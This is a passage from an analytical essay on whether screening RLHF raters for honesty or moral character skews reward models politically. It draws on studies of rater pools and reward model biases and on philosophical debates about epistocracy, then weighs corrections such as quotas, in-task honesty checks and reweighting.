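This doesn't establish that raters with stronger moral concerns are stricter. The researchers didn't measure the raters' values, and a shocking image could prompt both a high harm rating and a moral comment. Only 16.8% of the ratings had comments, and a third of the raters wrote none.

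The study is more informative about sex, which matters because screens on Honesty-Humility and moral identity would probably admit more women. On a scale from 0 to 4, women gave an average of 0.98 for how harmful they personally found an image, and men gave 0.77. If a screen raised the share of women from 50% to 60%, the overall average would rise by only 0.02. Women averaged 1.21 and men 1.13 when asked how harmful other people would find the image. This narrower gap suggests that the question's wording affects how much the pool's make-up matters.

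### Filtering out inconsistent raters also changes labels

A filter can change labels even when it has nothing to do with politics or character. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a rater as inconsistent on two similar prompts if the scores differed by at least 15 points. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

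Removing raters at random would also flip some labels, especially where few people rate each item, so inconsistency doesn't explain all of the 18.6%. But the change had a clear direction, because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but if the halves were equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

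Part of the gap may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who gives middling scores. The filter may therefore favour strict raters as well as careful ones.

Ideology, demographics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. A developer that used this filter and then checked the remaining raters' politics would probably have found almost no skew, even though the labels had become stricter. The result also suggests that a character questionnaire would be a poor way to find inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether their filter improves a reward model.

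### How much a reward model takes from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. The reward model starts with the language model's preferences, and training on raters' judgements then modifies them.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured those preferences in ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers used 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. They then compared the scores for words about personal freedom and achievement with those for words about love, friendship and family.

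When the prompts asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked words about freedom and achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about freedom or achievement. For Llama-based models, 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about freedom or achievement. The language models from which these reward models were built already differed in the same way.

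The two groups of models also differed on moral foundations. With the same positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and purity higher. This doesn't match the usual division between left and right, so calling either group conservative would be a mistake.

The researchers then trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The gap between the models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Training on more comparisons left a smaller gap, and largely closing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. OpenAI's InstructGPT project would have passed that number, since each of its 33,000 prompts produced at least six comparisons, though comparisons from the same prompt overlap.

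Even after training on 100,000 comparisons, reward models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from those built on the other two. Two models from other researchers, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, the method used to train them deliberately preserves more of the base model, which may be why the gap remained.

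The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed with training, which is evidence that ratings change a reward model's values. But both models learned from the same ratings, so the experiment can't show how much difference another pool of raters would make.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

A second study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), compared reward models with people instead of with each other. Elle tested whose survey answers seven open reward models would score highly. The test used questions on politics, science, personal relationships and other subjects from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, along with data from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models. For each question, Elle converted a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the percentages of people who chose each answer.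 The results range from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from .73 to .93 depending on the model. The models agreed much more about which groups they matched best. On the Pew questions, rankings of groups correlated .67 on average between models, and rankings of political parties correlated .83. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education most closely, and matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less well.

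If each developer's raters had passed their own outlook on to its model, the rankings should have differed more. The agreement suggests that the models share an influence, such as similar pretraining text or overlapping collections of comparisons. The measure may also contribute to the agreement, because a reward model with no strong preference among the answers gives each a similar percentage and so resembles any group whose members are evenly divided.

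### Political slant in a deployed system

A deployed system's slant can be hard to summarise. Sap and colleagues compared their raters' judgements of the 571 posts with scores from Perspective API, a tool that websites have used to detect toxic comments. On posts prejudiced against Black people, the tool's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (.29) than with those of people low in them (.17), although that difference could be due to chance. On posts in African American English, its scores were closer to the ratings of traditionalists.

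In the 21-country study, Davani and colleagues found that the tool agreed slightly more with people who cared more about preventing harm. The tool therefore resembled the right on some posts, but overall it resembled people with a concern more typical of the left. These results are from 2021 and 2023 and concern a classifier, so they are weak evidence about the politics of current chatbots.

They also don't show where the slant came from. It may have come from the people who labelled the training data, the choice of comments, or the definition of toxicity. Likewise, if a survey found that a chatbot leaned left, that alone couldn't show that its raters were the cause.

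### Other influences on the finished model

Raters also follow rules that others wrote. When Davani and colleagues gave half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language, differences between regions shrank but didn't disappear. Clear instructions can therefore reduce the effect of a skewed pool of raters, but they also reflect the outlook of whoever wrote them.

Many developers now use AI models to make some of the comparisons. In one approach, often called constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles, and an AI model judges which of two answers fits them better. The human raters' outlook may still affect the trained model indirectly, because the AI judge may have learned from human ratings.

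These influences can dilute a skew. Suppose human comparisons supply a fifth of the training signal on a contested question, and everything else is evenly balanced. The fall in raters' support from 50% to 41% would lower overall support only to about 48%. But if the other influences lean the same way as the raters, the skew will add to theirs.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, even though human feedback may become less important as developers rely more on tasks with checkable answers and on AI-generated data. Raters are most likely to meet contested questions in those three areas, so human comparisons may influence a model's answers to such questions more than their share of the whole training process suggests.

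### Compare two pools on the same items

Christian and colleagues kept the ratings the same and changed the base model. To test a character screen, a developer would do the reverse:

1. Give all applicants the character questionnaire. Form one pool from people who pass and another by drawing at random from everyone who applied.
2. Ask both pools to rate the same items, with the same instructions and pay.
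3. Compare the pools' average ratings on contested and uncontested items.
4. Train one reward model on each pool's ratings, using the same base model, settings and number of comparisons.
5. Compare the two models' scores on contested items that neither saw in training.

A separate group of people with known politics can identify the contested items. These should cover several subjects, because a pool can become stricter about one and more lenient about another, as happened with the posts about race and the swearing. Some items should also appear twice, so that the developer can tell how much of the difference between its pools comes from raters scoring the same item inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater in PRISM who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

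The developer should compare the direction of the ratings, because counting the items on which the two majorities disagree would be misleading. If a question divides a random pool evenly, two panels of five from that pool will reach different verdicts half the time. A panel from the screened pool and one from the random pool will also differ half the time, but the screened panel will reject the right's preferred answer more often than the random one.

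The test also needs many raters. Suppose the screen lowers support for the right's preferred answers from 50% to 41%. With 40 people in each pool, chance differences in their politics would give that 9-point gap a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, however many items each person rated. With 400 in each pool, the margin would be about ±4.

Before hiring two large pools, the developer can get a rough answer from the random pool alone. It can correlate people's character scores with their ratings and multiply the result by the selection intensity, as it did for politics. It can also compare high and low scorers who have the same politics. If their ratings still differ, balancing the pool between left and right won't remove the screen's effect.

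Two reward models trained on the same data can differ slightly by chance, so the developer should train several on each pool's ratings. The developer should also compare models trained on two random halves of the unscreened pool. If the screened and unscreened models differ no more than the models from those two halves, the test has found no effect of the screen. In the example with 41% support, the screened model should score the right's preferred answer about 0.36 points lower, relative to its rival, than the unscreened model does.

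The training need not be expensive. Christian and colleagues used base models of about two and three billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and published their code. Most of the cost would be the raters' pay. If the reward models differ, the developer still has to train a language model with each one and compare the language models' answers, because the other stages of training may shrink or magnify the difference.

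## Decide whether the skew makes the pool illegitimate

Suppose a developer finds that its character screen shifts the pool to the left and that this shift affects the ratings. Whether users or the public can fairly object depends on what the raters are for. A lean away from the public may not matter if the raters stand in for the developer's own staff, but it undermines any claim by the developer that they represent the public.

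### Three roles for raters

Coyne calls the raters' role *extension* when they apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, and the designers can overrule them. He puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers described the model as aligned to their own preferences and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

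In the *evidence* role, ratings give the designers a reason to believe something they might not have believed otherwise. The belief may be about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what the community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive.

In the *authority* role, ratings settle a question because of who the raters are. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature". Its members have to be a random or representative sample of the population, but they don't need to be experts. The developer also has to agree to let them decide.

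| Role | Whom to choose | Effect of a skew |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Matters only if it moves raters away from the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Matters if it removes people who notice what others miss |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know what others think | Misreports the public |
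| Authority | A random, representative sample | Removes the raters' claim to decide |

Under extension, a character screen is useful only if it selects people who are better at judging as the designers would. If the designers lean left, a screen that leans left may help. Users can still object to the designers' outlook, but balancing the pool politically wouldn't satisfy them, because the raters would still be imitating the same designers.

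Coyne considers the range of raters more important than their exact proportions when they provide evidence about facts, because people in a particular situation often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A devout Muslim may see that advice about a funeral would distress a grieving family, and a former soldier may see that advice to a veteran is dangerous. A screen that halves the number of such people may leave enough of them to point out the problem, but in a pool of 40 it could easily leave none.

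Proportions do matter when the ratings are used as evidence of public opinion. If the public is evenly split over an answer but only 41% of the screened pool supports it, as in the earlier example, the developer has mismeasured public opinion. Asking raters what most people would think, instead of what they think themselves, may reduce the error if they know people unlike themselves.

The skew does the most damage if the raters are supposed to have the authority to decide for everyone else. Nobody elected them, so they can claim that authority only if they are a fair sample of the people they decide for. A developer with users in many countries also has to say which public the raters should represent, because a sample of Americans has no such claim over users in Indonesia.

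The same pool can therefore be acceptable for some questions and illegitimate for others. Coyne assigns a model's tone to the designers, offensiveness to evidence about community standards, and political controversy to authority. His example of political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He accepts that the election question has a factual answer, but thinks that refusing to give it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Many people will reply that a chatbot shouldn't withhold an established fact because a panel voted against answering. His argument is stronger for a question such as abortion, on which reasonable people still disagree and no evidence settles the matter.

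Coyne also gives reasons for leaving some decisions with the developer. The developer has an interest in how its product responds, and if the developer decides, people know whom to hold responsible for harm. But this gives a few designers a great deal of power over what millions of people read.

### When a developer presents its own choices as the public's

Coyne uses *misattribution* to mean a public account of the raters' role that doesn't match how the developer uses them. For example, a company might remove every rater who disagreed with its staff, then say that its model reflects the values of ordinary people. The company would seem to share responsibility for the model's answers with the public while keeping most of the control. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term other philosophers use for shifting responsibility onto a technology.

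A character screen makes misattribution easier, because calling the raters honest and caring sounds better than saying they agree with the developer. But the developer chose the questionnaire, including whether a liking for luxury counts against someone and whether "loyal" is on the list of virtues. If those choices shifted the ratings, the result partly reflects the developer's own view of a good person, which the public had no part in choosing.

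The developer's response to a verdict it dislikes shows which role the raters have. If staff overrule the raters on abortion, or drop those who gave the unwelcome answer, the raters are extending the staff's judgement, even if the company publicly claims otherwise. Coyne considers it inconsistent to combine authority and extension, since the raters' authority depends on their independence from the designers.

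Some systems are hard to classify, such as "jury learning", a 2022 method in which the developer decides which groups of raters determine a result, and in what proportions. Coyne places it under authority. But choosing the groups gives the developer much of the power over the result, so a developer using the method would still have to defend the proportions it chose.

If a developer published the questionnaire, the cut-off and the measured skew, and said that it wanted raters with certain virtues, nobody could accuse it of passing off its views as the public's. People could still object that a widely used model should not be shaped by only one company's idea of virtue.

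### The case for choosing better judges

The argument for screening is that some people judge better than others, and bad judgments harm other people. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) makes this argument about voters by comparing them to jurors. Brennan imagines three juries: one ignores the evidence, one relies on wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and one is made up of Christians who convict a man for being a Muslim. He argues that a defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts and that enforcing them would be unjust. He concludes that incompetent or morally unreasonable people should not make important decisions that others are forced to obey, and that the same principle applies to elections.

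Each jury has a counterpart among raters: one who scores answers without reading them, one who marks down an accurate answer because it contradicts a conspiracy theory, and one who penalizes an answer for mentioning Islam politely. A developer seems to have little reason to keep any of them.

Brennan rejects verdicts because of how the jury reached them, even if they happen to be right, and by "morally reasonable" he doesn't mean having the correct moral beliefs. His principle therefore supports removing raters who judge carelessly or from prejudice, but not favouring careful raters of one outlook over careful raters of another.

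The principle also applies only to important decisions backed by force. Nobody forces most people to use a particular chatbot, so they have a weaker claim to competent raters than a defendant has to a competent jury. For the same reason, they have a weaker claim to a choice of raters that everyone can accept. Both claims grow stronger if a government uses the model to decide who gets benefits.

### Do the three scales pick out competent judges?

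The philosopher John Rawls described what a good moral judge would be like in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to find reasonable principles for settling conflicts of interest by studying the decisions of people who judge well, so he first had to say who those people are. He listed four marks:

- They have at least normal intelligence.
- They know ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case.
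- They are reasonable, which includes looking for arguments on both sides, reconsidering their opinions and allowing for their own biases.
- They understand the interests at stake, from experience or imagination, and give each the care they would give their own.

Rawls then added two conditions on any such list. It must not define competent judges by their verdicts or principles, because he planned to use their verdicts to support principles, and the argument would be circular. The traits must also help people come to know things. He thought it a mark of an ideology to reserve moral knowledge for a race, class or group whose defining features have no known connection with knowing anything.

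A correlation with politics doesn't by itself violate either condition. Even if open-mindedness were more common on one political side, it would still help people on both sides judge well. The conditions apply to the content of a scale's questions, and the three scales meet them to different degrees.

| Measure | Does it select people by their views? | Would the trait help someone judge well? |
|---|---|---|
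| Honesty-Humility | Not openly, though greed avoidance comes close to a view about wealth | Sincerity and fairness should make raters report what they really think, while greed avoidance has a less obvious use |
| Agreeableness | Not in HEXACO, but the NEO's tender-mindedness items do | Compassion helps if it extends to everyone affected, and politeness mainly helps people follow rules |
| Moral identity | Partly, through its list of virtues | Internalization may show that someone takes moral questions seriously, but symbolization has no clear use |

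None of the three measures knowledge, the habit of weighing both sides, or awareness of one's own bias. Compassion covers only part of Rawls's fourth mark, which requires judges to imagine what an interest means to the people who have it, including people whose preferences they don't share. A rater may feel for a tenant facing eviction but never consider a landlord who can't pay the mortgage.

A scale of actively open-minded thinking is closer to Rawls's list, if the developer avoids the versions that treat believers unfairly. But the list's neutrality is open to dispute. One of his tests of reasonableness is a willingness to use inductive logic (reasoning from evidence) to decide what to believe, and some religious people would reject that standard for their faith. Alican argues in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* (2017) that Rawls's results were from the beginning more doctrinaire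 than his promise of objectivity should have allowed.

Rawls set conditions on how a judgement was made as well as on the judge's character. He counted a judgement only if the judge would neither be punished for it nor gain from it, had looked carefully into the facts, and had heard from everyone concerned. A rater who has two minutes for each comparison and may lose the job for disagreeing with staff fails several of these tests, however virtuous they are.

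Rawls also required that competent judges largely agree. If a third decided a case one way, a third the other way and the rest didn't know, he would have discarded all their judgements on it. The skew matters most on such questions. If a screened pool of honest people divides 59 to 41 over a moral question, the question would count as unsettled under Rawls's method, despite the majority.

### Estlund's objection to rule by the wise

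In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund asks why wiser people should not have more political power and coins the word *epistocracy* for rule by those who know. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument he opposes in three premises: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule. Estlund attacks the last premise. According to a post called *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that expertise is enough to justify power over others.

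Estlund mainly argues against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He grants that education helps people govern well, but the educated may also share a bias that cancels the benefit. If people who sought education were more racist than others, for example, giving them more votes could make decisions worse.

He does not claim that this is true. In his view, political power needs a justification that nobody could reasonably reject, so a reasonable suspicion of such a bias is enough to defeat the proposal.

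One reply is that the government could correct the group by choosing educated people in the right proportions by race, class and sex, and then by religion if someone pointed out that omission. Estlund answers that the corrected group might still contain too many people with a bias that nobody can measure in practice, such as hidden racism, or might share some feature that nobody has thought of.

Ingham and Wiens (2021) generalize this suspicion into a point about selection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at risk. Similarly, a trait can improve a person's judgement even if the people who have it judge no better than others on average.

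Whatever leads some people to learn about politics may also affect their opinions. For instance, they may learn because they are partisans, and partisans may have worse judgment. Ingham and Wiens name personality as another possible problem, since traits such as conscientiousness affect both test results and political attitudes. In a character screen, the developer selects on personality directly, so it is no longer a hidden influence.

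They conclude only that nobody has good reason to expect the selected group to do better. The same conclusion applies to screening raters for good character. High scorers on Honesty-Humility lean left, but neither that lean nor their honesty shows how well they judge abortion or immigration.

### Replies, and what measurement changes

Brennan has defended epistocracy against this objection in several places. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (Brennan, 2018) separates the complaint that unequal representation is unfair in itself from the complaint that it will hurt people who are already disadvantaged. He answers that a concern for fair procedure doesn't lead to equal votes for everyone, and that the prediction of harm rests on doubtful assumptions. According to Ingham and Wiens, part of his case is that people mostly don't vote out of self-interest. That does little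 to answer the objection here, because raters can disagree along political lines about a racist joke without having anything to gain.

He gives a better reply in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020). Real electorates are skewed too, because richer and older people vote more, so the fair comparison is between real arrangements. Likewise, a developer that rejects a character screen may have to rely on a crowdwork platform that already leans left, or on a test of agreement with its own staff. A modest new skew does not settle the case against the screen if every alternative has one. But this reply does not justify adding to an existing skew.

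In the same piece, Brennan ranks eight systems by how much extra power they give to advantaged groups. Restricting the vote to people who pass a test ranks worst, below ordinary democracy, and a character screen works in much the same way. But the ranking doesn't fully apply to character screens. For example, a screen on Honesty-Humility would favour women, and nobody has shown that it favours the rich.

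His list includes, near the top, a lottery that López-Guerra proposed in his 2014 book *Democracy and Disenfranchisement*. Officials would draw people at random and train them before they vote. The training can improve the group without changing its make-up. Ingham and Wiens accept this version but object when Brennan adds a required exam, because the exam brings back selection. A developer that trains randomly chosen raters also avoids the objection, as long as it doesn't then dismiss those with low character scores.

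Mulligan (2015), in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, argues that if a reasonable suspicion of bias were enough for Estlund's objection to succeed, it would rule out democracy too, because ordinary voters may also have hidden biases. Estlund partly agrees. He says his argument can't show that equal voting is wiser, and that defenders of equal voting would have to appeal to something like fairness or equal respect. So suspicion alone doesn't favour a random pool as a source of evidence. But if the raters are meant to hold authority, a random draw has an advantage that doesn't depend on wisdom, because it gives everyone the same chance of being chosen.

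Estlund's argument applies to any group someone wants to favour. He also rejects the claim that victims of injustice should have more power because they understand justice better, since someone could reasonably suspect that injustice damages their judgement in other ways. A developer that gave extra weight to raters from minority groups on those grounds would face the same objection as one that favoured the virtuous. Coyne's case for a wide range of raters is easier to defend, because the developer can include people who may notice a harm without assuming they are right more often than others.

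Correcting for known differences works better for a screen than for Mill's educated voters, because a developer can measure far more. It can ask all applicants about their politics, religion, SDO and RWA, and match the pool on each. The conservatives who pass may still be atypical, as the research on moral identity and torture suggests.

But the developer can also compare the screened pool's ratings with a random pool's, as in the earlier test. Any hidden feature that affects the ratings should show up as a difference between the pools, even if nobody has identified the feature. If large pools give nearly the same ratings on a subject, Estlund's doubt about unknown features is much weaker for that subject.

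If the ratings differ, the doubt becomes much harder to dismiss, because the developer's own figures show that selecting for virtue changed the verdicts. Those figures can't establish which pool was right. Mulligan similarly points out that literacy is distributed unevenly by race and class, but that this correlation alone doesn't show that literate people govern worse. The developer then has to argue that the screened pool judges better, and a lean among honest people may look like evidence that it does.

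### If honest people lean one way, is that a reason to trust their outlook?

Suppose the best evidence shows that honest people really do lean left, and that the lean doesn't come from faulty questions. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. People who score high on honesty are more honest than others.
2. They are more likely to favour the left's answer to a disputed moral question.
3. Honest people are more likely to be right about moral questions.
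4. So their lean is a reason to think that the left's answer is right.

The argument has some merit. People trust honest witnesses more than liars, and someone who resists a bribe may also resist a convenient excuse. Modesty might help too, if people who don't think themselves special admit mistakes more easily. Rawls thought that principles which fit the settled judgements of competent judges would probably come close to reasonable ones.

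The third step is the weak point. An honest witness is reliable because they report what they saw, but an honest person answering a moral question reports what they believe, which can be false. The bribery and cheating games show that high scorers act more honestly when money is at stake, but they don't test whether high scorers reach better views on abortion or taxation.

Even if honesty helped each person see moral questions more clearly, honest people might still be right no more often than others, for the reason Ingham and Wiens give. Something else may make people both honest and left-wing. The twin study found that some of the same genes influence both Honesty-Humility and ideology, as one would expect if part of the link had nothing to do with seeing the truth.

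A small calculation shows how much depends on the explanation. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that the left or the right has the correct answer. Let *t* be the chance that the lean exists because honesty helps people find that answer. If it exists for some other reason, assume that it could as easily have gone either way. On learning that honest people lean left, this person's confidence in the left's answer should become:

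(1 + t) / 2

Confidence rises from 50% to 55% if *t* is 10%, and to 75% if *t* is 50%. A correlation of −.21 is compatible with either value of *t*. A larger sample would measure the correlation more precisely but wouldn't show why it exists.

The same argument supports conflicting conclusions. Polite people lean right once compassion is held constant, and conscientious people lean slightly right. Altruistic people lean left but are also more religious than average. If the lean of honest people is a reason to trust the left, then the lean of conscientious people is also a reason to trust the right, and the religiousness of altruistic people is a reason to believe in God. Someone could answer that honesty matters more to moral judgement than the other traits do, but they would need evidence for that.

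The lean also varies by country, from strong in Denmark to close to zero in the United States. The left may stand for different things in the two countries, but the link between character traits and party in Denmark seems a poor guide to whether inequality is unjust.

For some questions the inference would be sound. Ingham and Wiens give the example of engineers choosing between two designs for a bridge. Engineering knowledge may be more common in one class or sex, but that is no cause for concern if class and sex don't affect which design the engineers prefer. A developer could run a similar test by giving raters factual questions with known answers, some awkward for the left and some for the right. If high scorers did better on both, the developer would have reason to trust them more on politically charged facts. The test wouldn't work for moral questions, because they have no answer key.

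None of this counts against the left's outlook, or against the right's where the correlation runs the other way, because a view can be correct even if people hold it for reasons unrelated to its truth. On present evidence, the link between honesty and political lean is mostly a correlation. Agreement between honest people on the left and right would be better evidence that a view is correct, because a shared political bias would be less likely, though they could still share some other bias.

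### Honest work and moral wisdom

A developer can want honest raters without believing any of this. It needs people who read both answers, say what they think and don't charge for work they haven't done. Honesty is useful in all three roles, because a rater who clicks at random doesn't extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or represent anyone. People on the left and right can agree on this standard, so Estlund's objection has much less force against it.

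Screening for moral wisdom means choosing people because they are expected to give better answers to disputed questions. This assumes that virtuous people hold true values, which nobody has established. A developer that chose raters this way for questions about abortion or immigration would be relying on a claim that many users could reasonably reject.

The two aims call for different cut-offs. The need for honest work justifies turning away the few people who are likely to cheat, just as American courts draw jurors at random and then dismiss those who show bias. It doesn't justify keeping only the top tenth, because someone of average honesty can read two answers and choose between them. Rawls similarly required only normal intelligence, because he thought ordinary people have moral insight too.

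A screen with a good purpose can still make the pool unrepresentative. If right-wing applicants were more likely to cheat at the work, rejecting more of them could be fair to the applicants. But the pool would still have too few right-wing raters, and its ratings would misrepresent the public's opinions. The developer could defend its hiring but could not rightly claim that the pool represents the public.

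The developer can find out why it screens raters by asking whether it would keep the screen if randomly chosen raters worked just as carefully. If not, it was trying to prevent careless work. If it would keep the screen because it preferred the verdicts of the people who passed, it was choosing a moral outlook and should tell its users so.

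## Choose a correction and count its cost

A developer that only wants honest work can avoid most of the skew by rejecting the lowest scorers instead of picking the highest, and by checking for cheating within the rating tasks. A developer that wants a stricter questionnaire screen can change the questions, set quotas or reweight the ratings, though some of these may be illegal where its raters live. None of these corrections turns a screened pool into a random sample, and the developer needs a random sample if its raters are supposed to decide for the public.

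The table starts from a screen that keeps the top tenth of applicants on Honesty-Humility, and it assumes that this trait has its average correlation of −.21 with right-wing orientation. With no skew, 50% of the pool would come from the more right-wing half of applicants and 10% from the most right-wing tenth. For reweighting, the figures are each group's share of the total weight.

| Correction | From the right half | From the most right-wing tenth | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
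|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 4.6% | The full skew | Ratings differ from a random pool's |
| Reject only the bottom tenth | 48% | 9.2% | Most cheats get in | Cheating hardly falls |
| Keep the top tenth on fairness alone | 45% | 8.0% | More believers in the pool | The religious share climbs |
| Check honesty inside the tasks | About 50%, if both sides fail equally | About 10% | About an eighth more ratings | One side fails more often, but only on disputed subjects |
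| Separate cut-offs for left and right | 50% | 6.8% | Applicants have to reveal their politics | Many more applicants claim to be on the scarcer side |
| Reweight left and right | 50% | 6.6% | 9% of the effective sample | Right-wing raters judge unlike right-wing applicants drawn at random |
| Jury learning | As the developer chooses | As the developer chooses, if enough such raters passed | A very large pool | Predicted votes don't match real ones |

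### Reject the lowest scorers

If the developer rejects only the bottom tenth, the remaining applicants average 0.195 standard deviations above the original mean. At *r* = −.21, the pool moves 0.04 standard deviations to the left, compared with 0.37 if the developer keeps only the top tenth.

Of every 100 people rejected, about 65 still come from the right-wing half of applicants and 35 from the left-wing half, so a right-wing applicant is nearly twice as likely to be rejected. The pool hardly changes because so few people are rejected, but the developer still has to be able to defend the questions to them.

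The larger drawback of rejecting only the lowest scorers is that it removes few cheats. Suppose one applicant in ten would cheat, and the tendency to cheat correlates −.30 with the questionnaire score. Rejecting the bottom tenth removes about 22 of every 100 cheats, and cheats still make up 8.7% of the pool. Keeping only the top tenth would reduce that to 3%. The mild screen therefore avoids nearly all the skew but leaves most of the cheats in the pool, so the developer needs another way to find people who don't do the work.

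### Change the facets

Fairness, the facet about cheating and bribes, correlated only −.07 with right-wing orientation in the 33-country data. Selecting the top tenth on fairness alone would move the pool 0.12 standard deviations to the left, a third of the shift from selecting on the whole scale.

The same screen would favour more religious applicants. At a correlation of .20 with religiosity, the more religious half of applicants would supply about 64% of the pool. That imbalance is larger than the political one the screen leaves, but a developer that considered only politics would still judge the screen a success.

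The developer should combine the two remedies and use a longer test than the 60-item one, whose facet scores are unreliable. Rejecting the lowest-scoring tenth on fairness would make the pool about 0.01 standard deviations more left-wing and 0.04 more religious, shifts too small to matter in most pools.

### Check honesty inside the work

A developer can screen raters by what they do instead of asking them what they are like. In their 21-country study, Davani and colleagues mixed five undeniably inoffensive comments into the task and removed anyone who failed on one or more. Adding five checks to every 40 ratings raises the cost by about an eighth.

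That rule is harsh on careful people. Someone who slips on 2% of items has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of five checks. With ten checks and one mistake allowed, the developer would remove fewer than 2% of these raters. If each check offers two answers, only about 1% of people who click at random would pass.

These checks catch inattention more than dishonesty. To test honesty, the developer can ask raters whether they opened a long source document and check their answers against the system's log. It can also compare the hours they bill with the hours they worked. The developer should tell raters in advance that it runs such checks, but not where.

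The check items need answers that nobody reasonably disputes, such as which of two replies is in the language the user asked for. If the developer uses its own verdicts on offensive jokes as answers, it is testing outlook again. Coyne thinks the designers' labels are a suitable test only when raters are meant to copy the designers' judgement. He also thinks agreement between raters is the wrong test when the raters represent the public, because a fair sample of the public will disagree.

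A poorly chosen scoring rule can introduce a new skew. Davani and colleagues let raters answer that they did not understand a comment. Women gave this answer for about 5% of comments and men for 3%, and people over 50 gave it more often than younger people. Raters in North America and Western Europe gave it for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. A developer that treated this answer as a sign of carelessness would lose more women and older people, some of whom may only have been more candid.

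Filters that remove inconsistent raters need the same care, since one such filter made a pool's harm ratings stricter without any visible link to politics. The developer should check whether raters on the left and right fail at different rates, and whether removing those who fail changes the ratings on contested items.

### Quotas and separate cut-offs

The most direct way to restore balance is to admit the top tenth of the left half and the top tenth of the right half separately. At *r* = −.21, left-wing applicants would have to score 1.43 standard deviations above the overall average and right-wing applicants 1.10, instead of the single cutoff of 1.28 for everyone.

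This lowers the average honesty score of the people admitted only slightly, from 1.755 to 1.73. If 1,000 people apply for 100 places, about 15 right-wing applicants who would have missed the common cut-off replace about 15 left-wing applicants who would have met it. The left-wing applicants who lose places can object that people with lower scores got the job. If the developer has found that the scale underrates people on the right, it can give that as its reason. Otherwise it can only answer that the pool needs balance.

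A quota for the left and right halves doesn't correct the imbalance at the ends of the range. The most right-wing tenth rises from 4.6% to only 6.8% of the pool, because the screen still favours moderates within the right half. Dividing applicants into five bands would help, but a small pool may not have enough people to fill each band.

Quotas also make applicants' political answers less reliable, because the developer can no longer promise that those answers won't affect hiring. Once people learn that right-wing applicants face a lower cut-off, some will claim to be right-wing. Where the law allows it, the developer could instead use political answers that people gave earlier to a recruitment platform.

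Some characteristics are unsafe to ask about. Davani and colleagues limited their sex quotas to men and women because collecting data on other gender identities could endanger annotators in many countries. Asking about religion or opposition politics could also endanger them.

### Reweight the ratings

Reweighting keeps the same raters but changes how much each one counts. If the right half of applicants has fallen to 35% of the pool, the developer gives each person from that half a weight of .50 / .35 = 1.43, and everyone else a weight of .50 / .65 = 0.77. When training the reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison's influence by its rater's weight.

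Unequal weights make the result less precise, because it depends more on fewer people. The effective sample, as a share of the actual one, is:

1 / ((.35 × 1.43²) + (.65 × 0.77²)) = .91

A pool of 40 would then be about as informative as 36 equally weighted people. Using five political bands instead of two reduces the effective sample only slightly more, to 88% of the pool. The weights then run from about 0.64 to 1.84, and the most right-wing tenth recovers to about 8.5% of the total weight.

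Giving a group's ratings extra weight becomes much riskier when few of its members remain. Under the American symbolization screen, the most left-wing tenth of applicants shrank to 2.5% of the pool. In a pool of 40 that is one person, whose ratings would have to count four times. That person's mistakes and unusual opinions, about swearing for example, would also count four times in the model's training.

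The developer also has to know who made each rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include rater IDs, and without them nobody can correct the data afterwards. They also note that a bias shared by many raters reduces the number of independent judgements, so the effective sample may be smaller than the formula gives.

Whether to reweight depends on the raters' role. Coyne sees little reason to weight by group when raters extend the designers' judgement, but thinks it may be right when they provide evidence or hold authority. For questions about community standards, he also prefers to train on the percentage of raters who chose each answer rather than on the majority's answer. Training on percentages also helps when the pool is skewed, because a majority vote exaggerates the pool's lean.

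### The people who never got in

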